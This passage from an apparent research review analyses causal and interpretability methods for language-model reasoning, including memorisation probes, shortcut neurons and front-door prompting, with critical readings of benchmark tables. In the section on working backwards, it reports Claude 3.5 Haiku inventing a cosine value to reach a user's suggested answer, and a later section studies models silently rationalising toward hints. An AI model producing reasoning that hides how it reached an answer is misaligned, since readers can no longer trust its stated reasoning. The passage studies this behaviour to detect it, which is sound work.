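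| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

The gains are large on MMLU-Pro for some models and small elsewhere. The main results do not include a comparison with a random direction of the same length, tuned the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to this direction. The intervention also requires someone to have already classified each question by type.

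To test for memorisation, Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from the reasoning side. Accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. They take this as a sign that the models had memorised some GSM8K answers. This is better evidence than a drop on altered questions alone, because it compares the same intervention on familiar and unfamiliar questions. However, problems that a model solves less reliably may also be more sensitive to any disturbance.

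Another test was limited to 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered incorrectly and whose activations lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Moving the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because every answer was wrong to begin with, and a random change to the activations might also have corrected some of them.

The direction may partly reflect the wording or length of the questions. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B that sorted 400 questions into reasoning and recall with 99.75% accuracy. A classifier given only the words in the questions reached 96%. In an earlier version of the comparison, question length alone gave about 96.5%. Nabi did not intervene on the direction, so these results show only how easily such a direction can arise from differences in wording.

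The direction also changed with training. A direction recalculated after reinforcement learning still separated the two types almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the old one was 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A correction fitted to one version of a model may therefore not work for the next.

### Calculating and working backwards

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced individual answers in more detail, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute represents the network's activity as features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas". An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the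 answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers checked it by changing the same features in the real model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Both a shortcut and a two-step inference therefore contributed to the answer, so the question can't be classified as only "reasoning" or only "recall".

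A second case concerns the chain of thought. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, the graph showed it working backward from the user's suggested final answer of 4. The next step would multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8.

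As a further check, the researchers varied the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning always led to the user's suggested answer. In the square root problem, the model still computed 8 as the square root of 64. As in the experiments with hints, the suggestion shaped the earlier reasoning as well as the last step.

These cases were selected, so they don't show how often a model works backwards. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the network's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model used the suggestion.

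### Memorised test questions

In the clearest experiments on memorisation, researchers cause it deliberately. For *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on half of the GSM8K test set, and other copies on different data. They then looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, whose activations differed between the two groups. From these they chose about 5,000, just over 1% of all the neurons in a model, because replacing them lowered the contaminated models' scores but not the other models' scores.

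At every step, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones the original model produced on the same text. The table shows accuracy on the leaked questions before and after the replacement.

| Additional training data | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 40.0% |
| Test questions, seen once | 40.5% → 27.0% | 58.5% → 42.0% |
| Test questions, seen five times | 80.0% → 30.2% | 88.7% → 45.6% |
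| General instructions only | 20.2% → 21.5% | 42.5% → 43.0% |
| GSM8K's separate training questions | 35.0% → 28.5% | 49.6% → 45.3% |

The patch changes uncontaminated models little partly because Zhu and colleagues chose neurons with this property. A better test is whether the same neurons matter in a model contaminated with different questions. They do in LLaMA2-7B trained five times on questions from MAWPS, another set of word problems, where the patch lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 38.5%.

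The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Those models had been trained on GSM8K's training questions but not its test questions, and the patch removed some of their gains. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to removing an unfair familiarity with the format, but some of it could be real skill. MMLU scores changed by less than two points in the models they checked, while MAWPS scores rose or fell by up to about five points.

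Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation that researchers had not introduced on purpose. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that could complete truncated MATH-500 problems and improved even when its training rewarded wrong or random answers. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, but accuracy on LiveMathBench, the control benchmark of newer problems, stayed at 70%.

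The size of the effect is hard to assess because the original model already scored 78% on this leaked set, although the definition implies that it should have failed those questions. It may get some of them right on one attempt and wrong on another. Mixing layers from two versions of the model can also itself hurt performance. On another benchmark, MinervaMath, a hybrid that kept only the newly trained layers 21 and 22 scored 32%, compared with 50% for the original model.

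### Adjusting, detecting and suppressing

Researchers could use an internal sign of memorisation in three ways. The first is as a proxy in a back-door adjustment, representing something that preceded the prompt, such as where the question came from.

Adjusting for even a good stand-in would leave much of the confounding in place. Suppose, in the worked example, a probe (a classifier trained on activations) identifies copied questions with 90% accuracy, whether or not a question contains the familiar phrase. Adjusting for its output reduces the observed gap from 0.44 to 0.31, still above the true effect of 0.20. In practice, the phrase would probably influence the probe's output too, which would bias the estimate further. If the activations the probe reads also affect the answer, adjusting for them would remove part of the phrase's real effect.

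*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) tests a related idea, using features extracted from a text to adjust for confounders recorded in it. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features. Results on four partly simulated tests were mixed, and the paper advises caution about adjustment methods whose workings are hard to inspect.

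A probe can also flag individual queries, which no population-level adjustment can do. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. They tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using cases where the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. Before the model wrote anything, the probes ranked a case where the hint would change the answer above one where it would not 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

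Probes that read the model's activity at the end of its reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, which read the full text, at telling whether the model had switched to the hinted answer or would have chosen it anyway. But a model usually needs no hint to choose a correct option, so a probe could do well on this task by detecting whether the hinted option is correct. The researchers also did not test whether the activity the probes read affects the answer. In Qwen and Gemma, probes could recover the hinted option even when the model had not followed the hint, so finding information in a model's activity does not show that the model uses it.

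Yan and colleagues used a probe at layer 19 to score each prompt, and halved the activations of 50 neurons when the score was unusually high. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer during the suspect training, and accuracy on those 128 questions fell from 100% to 85.2%. It flagged none of 230 questions from three newer benchmarks and 3 of 100 from a fourth, where accuracy fell from 36% to 35%.

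The loss of accuracy on newer questions was small because the intervention was almost never applied to them, so the small loss does not show that suppression is harmless. On the MATH-500 questions, accuracy started at 100% and could only fall, so researchers would need to halve the activations of 50 random neurons on the same prompts to tell a loss of memorised answers from general damage. Yan and colleagues describe their method as a way to audit scores, not to improve reasoning. For someone who only wants correct answers, the 19 lost answers are a drawback.

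### Features that only correlate with the answer

Most of these methods begin by finding activations that vary with some behaviour, and confounding can return at this stage. If two features are often active together and only one affects the answer, both will correlate with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

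They compare such rankings with the estimated effect of a small intervention,

α = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H),

where H is the activations, Δ(H) is the change made to them, and ∇F(H) is how sensitive the output F is to each activation. Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, these sensitivities correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from correlations were correct in 17% to 35%.

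Guo and colleagues also prove that observation alone cannot determine the effect of moving activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally. Two networks could behave identically on every ordinary prompt but respond differently to such a change. In the study's data, nearly all of a typical intervention lay in such directions, partly because the researchers compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which can cover only a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers who have the network's weights can still calculate what the intervention does, but they may learn little from its effect about how the network normally produces an answer.

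These interventions require access to the model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude 3.5 Haiku because they work for its developer, while most of the other experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The *Hairspray* error came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has not released, so outsiders cannot patch the activations at "Jaret" to learn whether the model copied the name from the question. They could try this on an open model that makes the same mistake, but the result might not apply to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons involved differed greatly even between LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B.

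## Benchmark trials of front-door prompting

Researchers who apply the front-door formula to prompts judge their methods mainly by benchmark accuracy, and they usually report higher scores than self-consistency achieves. But their methods generate more text than self-consistency does with the same number of initial chains, and most of them show the model examples of mistakes from a training set, with corrections. Either the extra text or the corrected examples could raise accuracy without removing any confounding.

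### The steps of Causal Prompting

Zhang and colleagues call their method Causal Prompting. It handles each test question in six steps:

1. Put worked examples of similar questions in the prompt and sample 40 chains of thought.
2. Convert each chain into a list of numbers with an encoder, a small network trained to give similar texts similar numbers, and sort the chains into eight clusters.
3. Keep only the chain closest to the centre of each cluster.
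4. For each central chain, search a training set for wrong chains that resemble it. Put up to three of them in a new prompt, each followed by a correct chain for the same training question.
5. Add the test question and the central chain to this prompt, ask the model to improve the reasoning, and sample 10 answers.
6. Weight each cluster's answers by its share of the original 40 chains, and choose the answer with the highest total.

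If cluster k contains n_k chains, and a_k of its 10 revised answers are A, then the score of A is

Score(A) = Σ_k (n_k / 40) × (a_k / 10).

The cluster sizes stand in for P(c | q) in the front-door formula, and the revised answers stand in for the average over queries.

A question that goes through every step requires 120 generated texts, three times as many as self-consistency with 40 chains. The method also needs a training set with known answers, and these sets had between 1,744 and 7,473 questions, depending on the task. For mathematics, the researchers took the correct chains from the datasets' own solutions. For the other tasks, they gave the model the right answers to questions it had gotten wrong and asked it to write reasoning that led to them.

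### Two votes in detail

Zhang and colleagues report the full vote count for a GSM8K question about a merchant choosing between jewelry worth $5,000, expected to rise by 2.5%, and electronics worth $8,000, expected to rise by 1.2%. The jewelry would bring the larger profit, $125 compared with $96. Of the model's 40 reasoning chains, 19 ended in $96 and 18 in $125, so self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, chose the wrong one.

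| Cluster's share of chains | Answer of central chain | Revised answers of $125 (out of 10) | Revised answers of $96 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | $125 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.025 | $125 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.075 | $125 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.025 | $96 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.150 | $96 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.025 | $125 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.150 | $125 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.175 | $125 | 10 | 0 |

The weighted scores are

$125: 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 1 + 0.075 × 1 + 0.025 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.175 × 1 = 0.755

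$96: 0.025 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.1725.

The right answer, $125, wins easily, but not because of the corrections. Before any revision, six of the eight central chains already ended in $125, and their clusters held 82.5% of the chains. Revision lowered the answer's score from 0.825 to 0.755.

The change came from the clustering. Those six clusters contain 33 chains, but only 18 of the 40 chains answered $125, so at least 15 of the 33 gave a different answer. The encoder had grouped chains with similar wording, and the vote then counted each chain as if it had the same answer as its cluster's central chain. That helped here, but the same process could turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

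A second printed vote concerns a HotpotQA question whose answer is Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart. He wins with a score of 0.32, ahead of "John Walton" with 0.2925 and "John" with 0.1925. These two wrong answers refer to the same man and together score 0.485, so Sam Walton wins only because the vote counts them separately.

### Results against self-consistency

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on seven tasks. The table lists accuracy with self-consistency first, then with Causal Prompting. For HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages, it shows the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

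| Task | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.92% → 36.47% | 82.41% → 87.95% | 80.21% → 85.44% |
| MATH (algebra only) | 6.32% → 8.76% | 56.61% → 62.76% | 58.38% → 70.18% |
| HotpotQA | 49.30% → 52.20% | 52.70% → 58.50% | 41.60% → 58.20% |
| MuSiQue | 31.16% → 34.68% | 41.37% → 48.07% | 46.27% → 50.13% |
| Sentiment | 53.70% → 67.55% | 75.92% → 79.06% | 74.59% → 80.13% |
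| Inference from a premise | 33.57% → 50.83% | 65.15% → 67.97% | 66.88% → 71.93% |
| Fact-checking | 72.20% → 81.07% | 83.87% → 86.67% | 82.73% → 86.53% |

Causal Prompting scored higher in all 21 comparisons, but it did not always revise its answer to every question. It could keep the self-consistency answer if that answer received a large enough share of the 40 votes. When the researchers revised every answer in the three classification tasks, LLaMA-3's accuracy dropped significantly. They explain that the wrong and correct chains in the prompt usually have opposite labels, which can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

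The main results use the best threshold for each model and task. The researchers apparently chose these thresholds on the test questions, since they list only training and test sets. A threshold of zero would revise nothing and leave the self-consistency answers unchanged, so the best threshold could hardly do worse than self-consistency. Choosing thresholds this way matters less for LLaMA-3 on mathematics and the two fact-combining tasks, where revising everything worked best.

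The large gain for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA may be partly due to a problem with the baselines. GPT-3.5 matched the reference only 2.1% of the time when it answered directly and 11.7% of the time with a single chain of thought. In Zhao and colleagues' own comparison with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, those figures were 41.2% and 43.9%, while self-consistency scored 51.0% and Causal Prompting 51.1%. The two studies used different documents and settings, but the second offers almost no support for an improvement over self-consistency on this task.

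To check whether the method reduced bias, Zhang and colleagues also compared results on original and altered test items. In the sentiment task, the altered reviews reverse the opinion of the feature being asked about, reverse opinions of other features, or add features with the opposite sentiment. LLaMA-3's accuracy on these reviews rose from 73.53% to 78.69%, a net gain of 64 correct answers out of 1,239. On the original reviews, it fell from 80.56% to 79.78%, a net loss of 5 out of 638. Across three models and three classification tasks, accuracy improved more on the altered items than on the originals in seven of nine cases.

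A method that removes reliance on superficial cues should produce this pattern, but so could one that makes a model more likely to change its answers. Every example in the revision prompt shows reasoning that needs correcting. Changing answers more often helps when many first answers are wrong and hurts when most are right. With LLaMA-2, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 73.0% on the original reviews and rose from 42.6% to 64.7% on the altered ones. If revision corrected 54% of the wrong answers and made 21% of the right ones wrong in both sets, the new figures would be 72.8% and 64.7%. Two adjustable rates can fit many pairs of results, so this match shows only that the pattern can arise without any debiasing, not that it did.

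### Where the gains come from

Zhang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using LLaMA-3-8B.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 82.41% | 56.61% | 52.70% | 41.37% |
| Full method | 87.95% | 62.76% | 58.50% | 48.07% |
| Random corrections | 86.13% | 52.99% | 56.90% | 47.38% |
| Eight random chains, equal weights | 84.46% | 56.70% | 56.40% | 47.12% |
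| Central chains, equal weights | 81.35% | 45.07% | 55.10% | 41.29% |

Replacing similar corrections with random ones lowered accuracy on MATH by almost 10 points, to below that of self-consistency. On the other three tasks, the method kept between 67% and 90% of its advantage.

Similar corrections probably help because they show the model how to solve a similar problem. The researchers instead take these drops as evidence that similar examples allow a more accurate estimate of the reasoning's effect on the answer. But the formula's weights do not depend on the chain of thought, and random training examples fit that requirement better than the nearest matches do. If the gains came from following the formula, random corrections should work at least as well as similar ones.

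The clustering results don't support the causal account either. Eight chains drawn at random represent the model's reasoning in the right proportions on average, so giving them equal weight is a sound way to estimate P(c | q). Clustering may improve on this by reducing chance variation, or because central chains tend to be better reasoned. But giving the central chains equal weight misrepresents the model's reasoning, because in the merchant example a cluster with one chain would count as much as a cluster with 15.

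Some of the differences of a few points between versions may also be noise rather than effects of the part that changed. In another test, the researchers sampled only eight chains in the first round and put each in its own cluster. This should be equivalent to drawing eight of the 40 chains at random, yet it scored 82.11% on GSM8K and 42.40% on MuSiQue, compared with 84.46% and 47.12% for the random draw.

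There is good evidence that the second round, and not just extra sampling, contributes to the gains. When the researchers gave both methods equal compute on LLaMA-3, with up to 100 chains for self-consistency, Causal Prompting was more accurate. Its accuracy also kept rising after self-consistency's had levelled off.

However, the self-consistency prompts contained correct examples but no corrected mistakes, which could account for the difference. Causal Prompting also adjusted how much computation it used by revising answers only for questions with divided votes. Self-consistency could have used its extra samples only on those questions too.

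### Altering the documents

Other methods work on questions that come with documents. For DeCoT, Junda Wu and colleagues (2024) treat the documents as an instrumental variable. Such a variable changes the cause under study, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Researchers can then change the instrument to learn the cause's effect.

Suppose altering a document raises the share of chains containing a certain step from 30% to 80%, and the share of a certain answer from 25% to 45%. If the document affects the answer only through that step, and the step always has the same effect, then the step raises the chance of the answer by 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. But the document, like the question, stays in the model's context, so it may also affect the answer directly.

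According to Zhao and colleagues, DeCoT accepts a chain of thought if its estimated average effect on the answer is positive. In their tests, DeCoT's answers matched the reference answers more often than self-consistency's did, by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points depending on the model. Li and colleagues tested DeCoT with GPT-3.5 on four datasets. It scored slightly worse than self-consistency on three of them and 10 points better on the fourth, a fact-checking dataset.

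Zhao and colleagues' own method, Conditional Front-Door Prompting, starts with 30 chains in five clusters. The model picks the five names or other entities in the documents that are most relevant to the question and invents a replacement for each. The researchers then make five altered versions of the documents, each with four of the five replacements, and have the model write new chains for each version.

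For a central chain with answer a, the score adds up the following product over the altered versions:

The formula multiplies the weight of the version by the share of new chains similar to the central chain and by the share of those similar chains whose answer is not *a*.

The method therefore favours answers that change when the documents change. Some invented numbers show how it could select "Marie" in the *Hairspray* example. Suppose six of every 10 new chains resemble the central chain that led to "Marie", and five of those six now give another answer because the cast list no longer includes Kerry Butler. The score for "Marie" is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Suppose six of every 10 also resemble the chain that led to "Jaret", but only one of those six gives another answer, because "Jaret" still appears in the question. The score for "Jaret" is 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, so the method selects "Marie".

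Zhao and colleagues label the last factor P(A | c, q, e), the probability of answer A, but it is the probability of any answer other than A. A model that reads the altered cast list correctly will rarely say "Marie", so the quantity in the formula would count against the right answer.

The score is still a reasonable heuristic. If an answer changes with the documents, the model probably took it from them rather than from memory. But the score would penalise a correct answer that does not depend on the replaced names, and it could reward a chain whose answers vary for no good reason.

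The table gives exact-match scores for LLaMA-3-8B on SciQ's science questions and on three benchmarks that require combining facts.

| Method | SciQ | HotpotQA | WikiHop | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 60.86% | 36.30% | 26.60% | 21.48% |
| DeCoT | 62.18% | 43.30% | 24.25% | 21.14% |
| Causal Prompting | 61.59% | 42.74% | 25.20% | 22.13% |
| Conditional Front-Door Prompting | 63.12% | 47.80% | 27.20% | 24.35% |
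| The same, with randomly chosen entities | 60.57% | 44.80% | 26.30% | 22.50% |

HotpotQA accounts for two-thirds of the method's total gain over self-consistency with this model. Averaged over the four datasets, the gain was 4.3 points with LLaMA-3, 3.1 with GPT-3.5 and 2.7 with LLaMA-2. When the researchers chose the entities at random, the method scored slightly lower than self-consistency on SciQ and WikiHop. This fits the heuristic, because replacing irrelevant names reveals little about whether an answer depends on the documents.

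In a further test, the researchers added irrelevant content to the SciQ documents. Conditional Front-Door Prompting's score fell by 0.8 points, compared with 4.1 for self-consistency. Resistance to distracting text is useful, but irrelevant sentences are not a confounder, because they do not cause both the question and the answer.

The second round of this method contains no labelled corrections, so they cannot explain its gains. But it requires new chains for five altered versions of the documents, and the researchers do not compare it with self-consistency given the same amount of compute.

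### Versions for sentiment and short reasoning

Ren and colleagues adapted Causal Prompting to reviews that imply an opinion. The model identifies the feature under discussion, infers the opinion, then labels it as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers sampled 20 chains, sorted them into 8 clusters for restaurant reviews and 12 for laptop reviews, and generated five revised answers per cluster. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds.

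| Model | Restaurants, implied opinions | Laptops, implied opinions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55.67 → 62.37 | 50.73 → 57.25 |
| NVIDIA's 253-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model | 67.79 → 71.63 | 65.71 → 73.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.84 → 67.64 | 52.15 → 65.47 |

On altered versions of all the laptop reviews, including those with explicit opinions, the NVIDIA model's score fell by 10.8 points with self-consistency and 3.5 with the new method. But it fell by only 4.2 points with THOR, an earlier method that uses similar reasoning stages and takes a vote, so the staged prompt may account for much of the robustness. Using random demonstrations or dropping the clustering lowered scores, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

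Li and colleagues replace full chains of thought with sketches, short notes made of key terms or equations, to reduce computation. They sample nine sketches, group them into four clusters and generate three revised answers for each cluster, 21 texts in all. They vary the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, from 0 to 2 across the nine sketches, so the cluster sizes do not estimate how often the model would write each kind of sketch at any one temperature.

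The researchers use a classifier to choose between the standard and conditional front-door formulas for each question. Because they keep the documents fixed, the extra term in the conditional formula multiplies every answer's score by the same number. The choice of formula therefore cannot change which answer scores highest.

With GPT-3.5, the sketch method scored 81.50% on GSM8K, compared with 62.00% for self-consistency. On fact-checking, it scored 79.48%, compared with 54.62% for self-consistency. The older Causal Prompting scored higher than the sketch method on GSM8K, at 84.18%, and on a test of common sense.

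Some of these scores are hard to trust. On GSM8K, self-consistency with LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 30.77%, less than a single chain of thought (38.10%) and far below the 82.41% that Zhang and colleagues report for a similar model. On MuSiQue, the sketch method's exact-match score (77.01%) is higher than its F1 score (67.15%). For these questions, F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference, so every exact match gets full marks and the F1 score cannot be lower than the exact-match score.

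In the ablations, random corrections lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 0.25 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on fact-checking, so most of the advantage over self-consistency remained. Removing the weights had the largest effect, with the MuSiQue score falling from 77.01% to 62.45%. Shortening the reasoning to sketches reduced accuracy, since full chains scored 2 to 5 points higher on three of the mathematics, common-sense and fact-checking datasets.

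### Stereotypes and newer models

*Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-round procedure to social stereotypes. One of its benchmarks, BBQ, asks questions such as which of two people is a risk-taker. The text may not give enough information to tell, in which case the right answer is that one can't answer. The table shows average accuracy over BBQ's 11 categories, calculated from the paper's results.

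| Model | Self-consistency | Front-door method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 85.7% | 95.7% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 97.7% | +8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% | 96.1% | +1.5 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 97.0% | 96.8% | −0.2 |

The method helped most where self-consistency did worst. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy on questions about age rose from 50.5% to 99.0%. Qwen-3 had little room to improve and showed no gain.

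The corrections are a likely reason for the improvement. They come from the same benchmark and show reasoning that relies on a stereotype, followed by reasoning that leads to the right answer, so the model can learn from them that "can't answer" is often correct. An instruction to avoid bias, with no examples, raised LLaMA-3's accuracy on age questions from 66.5% to 94.5%, close to the full method's 99.5%.

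Yang and colleagues also give two different rules for the final vote. Their formula weights the revised answers by cluster size, as Causal Prompting does. Their listed algorithm instead multiplies each answer's revised shares by its share of the first-round vote. These rules can disagree. In their example about a retiree and a high schooler, the first-round vote gave "the high schooler" 0.6 and "can't answer" 0.3, and the three clusters had weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that "can't answer" received 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 of the revised answers, and "the high schooler" received the rest:

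| Rule | "Can't answer" | "The high schooler" |
|---|---|---|
| Formula: cluster sizes | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Algorithm: first-round shares | 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.57 | 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.66 |

The formula selects the right answer, but the algorithm selects the stereotype. The algorithm carries the first-round bias into the final vote and cannot select an answer that received no first-round votes.

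Their second benchmark, StereoSet, tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences. If LMS is the percentage of cases where the model prefers a meaningful option to a meaningless one, and SS is the percentage of its meaningful choices that are stereotypical, the combined score is

LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

A perfect score of 100 requires meaningful choices divided equally between stereotypes and their opposites. When filling in a word within a sentence, Qwen-3 scored 80 with self-consistency and 86 with the full method. Using random demonstrations instead of similar ones lowered the full method's score to 80, and reversing the order of the similar ones lowered it to 78. Nothing in the front-door formula implies that the order should matter. When choosing a following sentence, Qwen-3 scored 65 with self-consistency, 92 with the full method, and 86 with either variant. These differences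 are uncertain because each set contains only about 100 test items.

The newest models in these trials, Qwen-3-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's version of Llama 3.1, are from 2025. Most of the evidence comes from the older LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and GPT-3.5. The results for Qwen-3 differ between the two benchmarks, so they don't show whether a current model would benefit from front-door prompting.

### A trial that would isolate the adjustment

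None of these trials separates causal adjustment from everything else that the methods change. The equal-cost comparison controls for sampling but not for labelled corrections, and the ablations keep the corrections in every version. A better trial would use the same training examples and the same number of generated texts throughout, and would choose any threshold on separate validation questions. For Causal Prompting, it could compare five versions:

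| Version | First round | Second round | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| More self-consistency | 120 chains with correct examples | None | Majority |
| Corrections from the start | 120 chains with mistakes and corrections | None | Majority |
| Revision without corrections | 40 chains | Eight random chains, 10 revisions each, no labelled examples | Majority |
| Revision with corrections | 40 chains | Eight random chains, 10 revisions each, similar corrections | Majority |
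| Causal Prompting | 40 chains | Eight central chains, 10 revisions each, similar corrections | Weighted by cluster size |

If the second version matched Causal Prompting, labelled corrections would be enough to explain Causal Prompting's gains. Comparing the third and fourth versions would show how much corrections add to revision, and comparing the last two would show how much clustering adds. If one version is right and the other wrong on 8% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.8 points. A real difference of two or three points would usually be detectable, especially if the researchers repeated each version several times.

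Higher accuracy in the last version would still not show that the method removes confounding. To test that, researchers could build a set of questions like the one in the worked example, where copied questions contain a familiar phrase more often than others. They could then insert and delete the phrase at random to measure its true effect on the stock answer. In the example, that effect was 0.2, while the gap on the unedited questions was 0.44. A method that removes confounding should bring the gap on the unedited questions close to 0.2. The other four versions would need the same test, because better reasoning can also reduce the gap by making stock answers rarer.

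## Trials of other corrections: subtracting priors, swapping names, retraining

Front-door prompting is meant to correct for a hidden factor that nobody has identified. Other corrections need no mediator, but someone must first specify the unwanted influence, whether a preference for certain answers, a name, a social category or the source of a text.

### Subtracting a model's default answer

A model may favour some answers regardless of the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced this bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to how often each answer appears in the demonstrations, which answer comes last, and how common each answer's words are in the pre-training text. Reversing the order of two demonstrations lowered a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%, where guessing would score about 50%. On a test with 14 equally common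 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the leaning by putting "N/A" in place of the test question and keeping the rest of the prompt. It then scores each answer as

Score(A) = P(A | question) / P(A | "N/A").

Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being a positive review. Suppose it gives a real review 58% for positive and 42% for negative. The scores are

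Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10,

so the answer changes to negative. With two options, calibration simply moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

This correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9% without demonstrations and from 61.0% to 85.9% with four. It made little difference where the model was already accurate. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The largest loss in the main results was 2.4 points.

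The method assumes that every answer should be equally likely when the input has no content. If the model's leaning toward one answer is well founded, subtracting it removes useful knowledge. For example, if 80% of a shop's reviews are positive, the model also gives "N/A" an 80% chance of being positive, and its probabilities are accurate, calibration would label a review with a 70% chance of being positive as negative. It would be wrong about 70% of such reviews.

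The placeholder can also have a meaning of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both the sentence and the question with "N/A" makes the two texts identical, which pushes the model towards "yes". Subtracting that preference can add a bias against "yes" on real questions.

Calibration can correct a model's general leaning toward an answer, but not the link between particular wording and a particular answer that the causal prompting papers describe. For a given prompt template, the formula divides the odds of an answer by the same number whatever the question. If a familiar phrase in the question doubles the odds of a stock answer, it still doubles them after calibration.

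### Contrasting answers with and without documents

Context-aware decoding subtracts a model's prior separately for each question. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) compared a model's token probabilities with and without the documents in the prompt and amplified the difference. This improved the factual accuracy of LLaMA's summaries by 14.3%, and it was particularly effective when the documents contradicted what a model had learned in training.

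A simple rule of this kind is

Score(A) = P(A | question, documents) × [P(A | question, documents) / P(A | question)]^α,

where α sets the strength of the contrast. The table applies it with α = 1 to two sets of invented probabilities.

| Case | Answer | With documents | Without documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hairspray* | "Marie" (right) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| *Hairspray* | "Jaret" (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
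| Well-known fact, misleading document | Right answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Well-known fact, misleading document | Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 |

The contrast corrects the *Hairspray* answer but makes the other one wrong, because the model's memory was right in that case. With these numbers, both answers are right only if α is between about 0.17 and 0.23.

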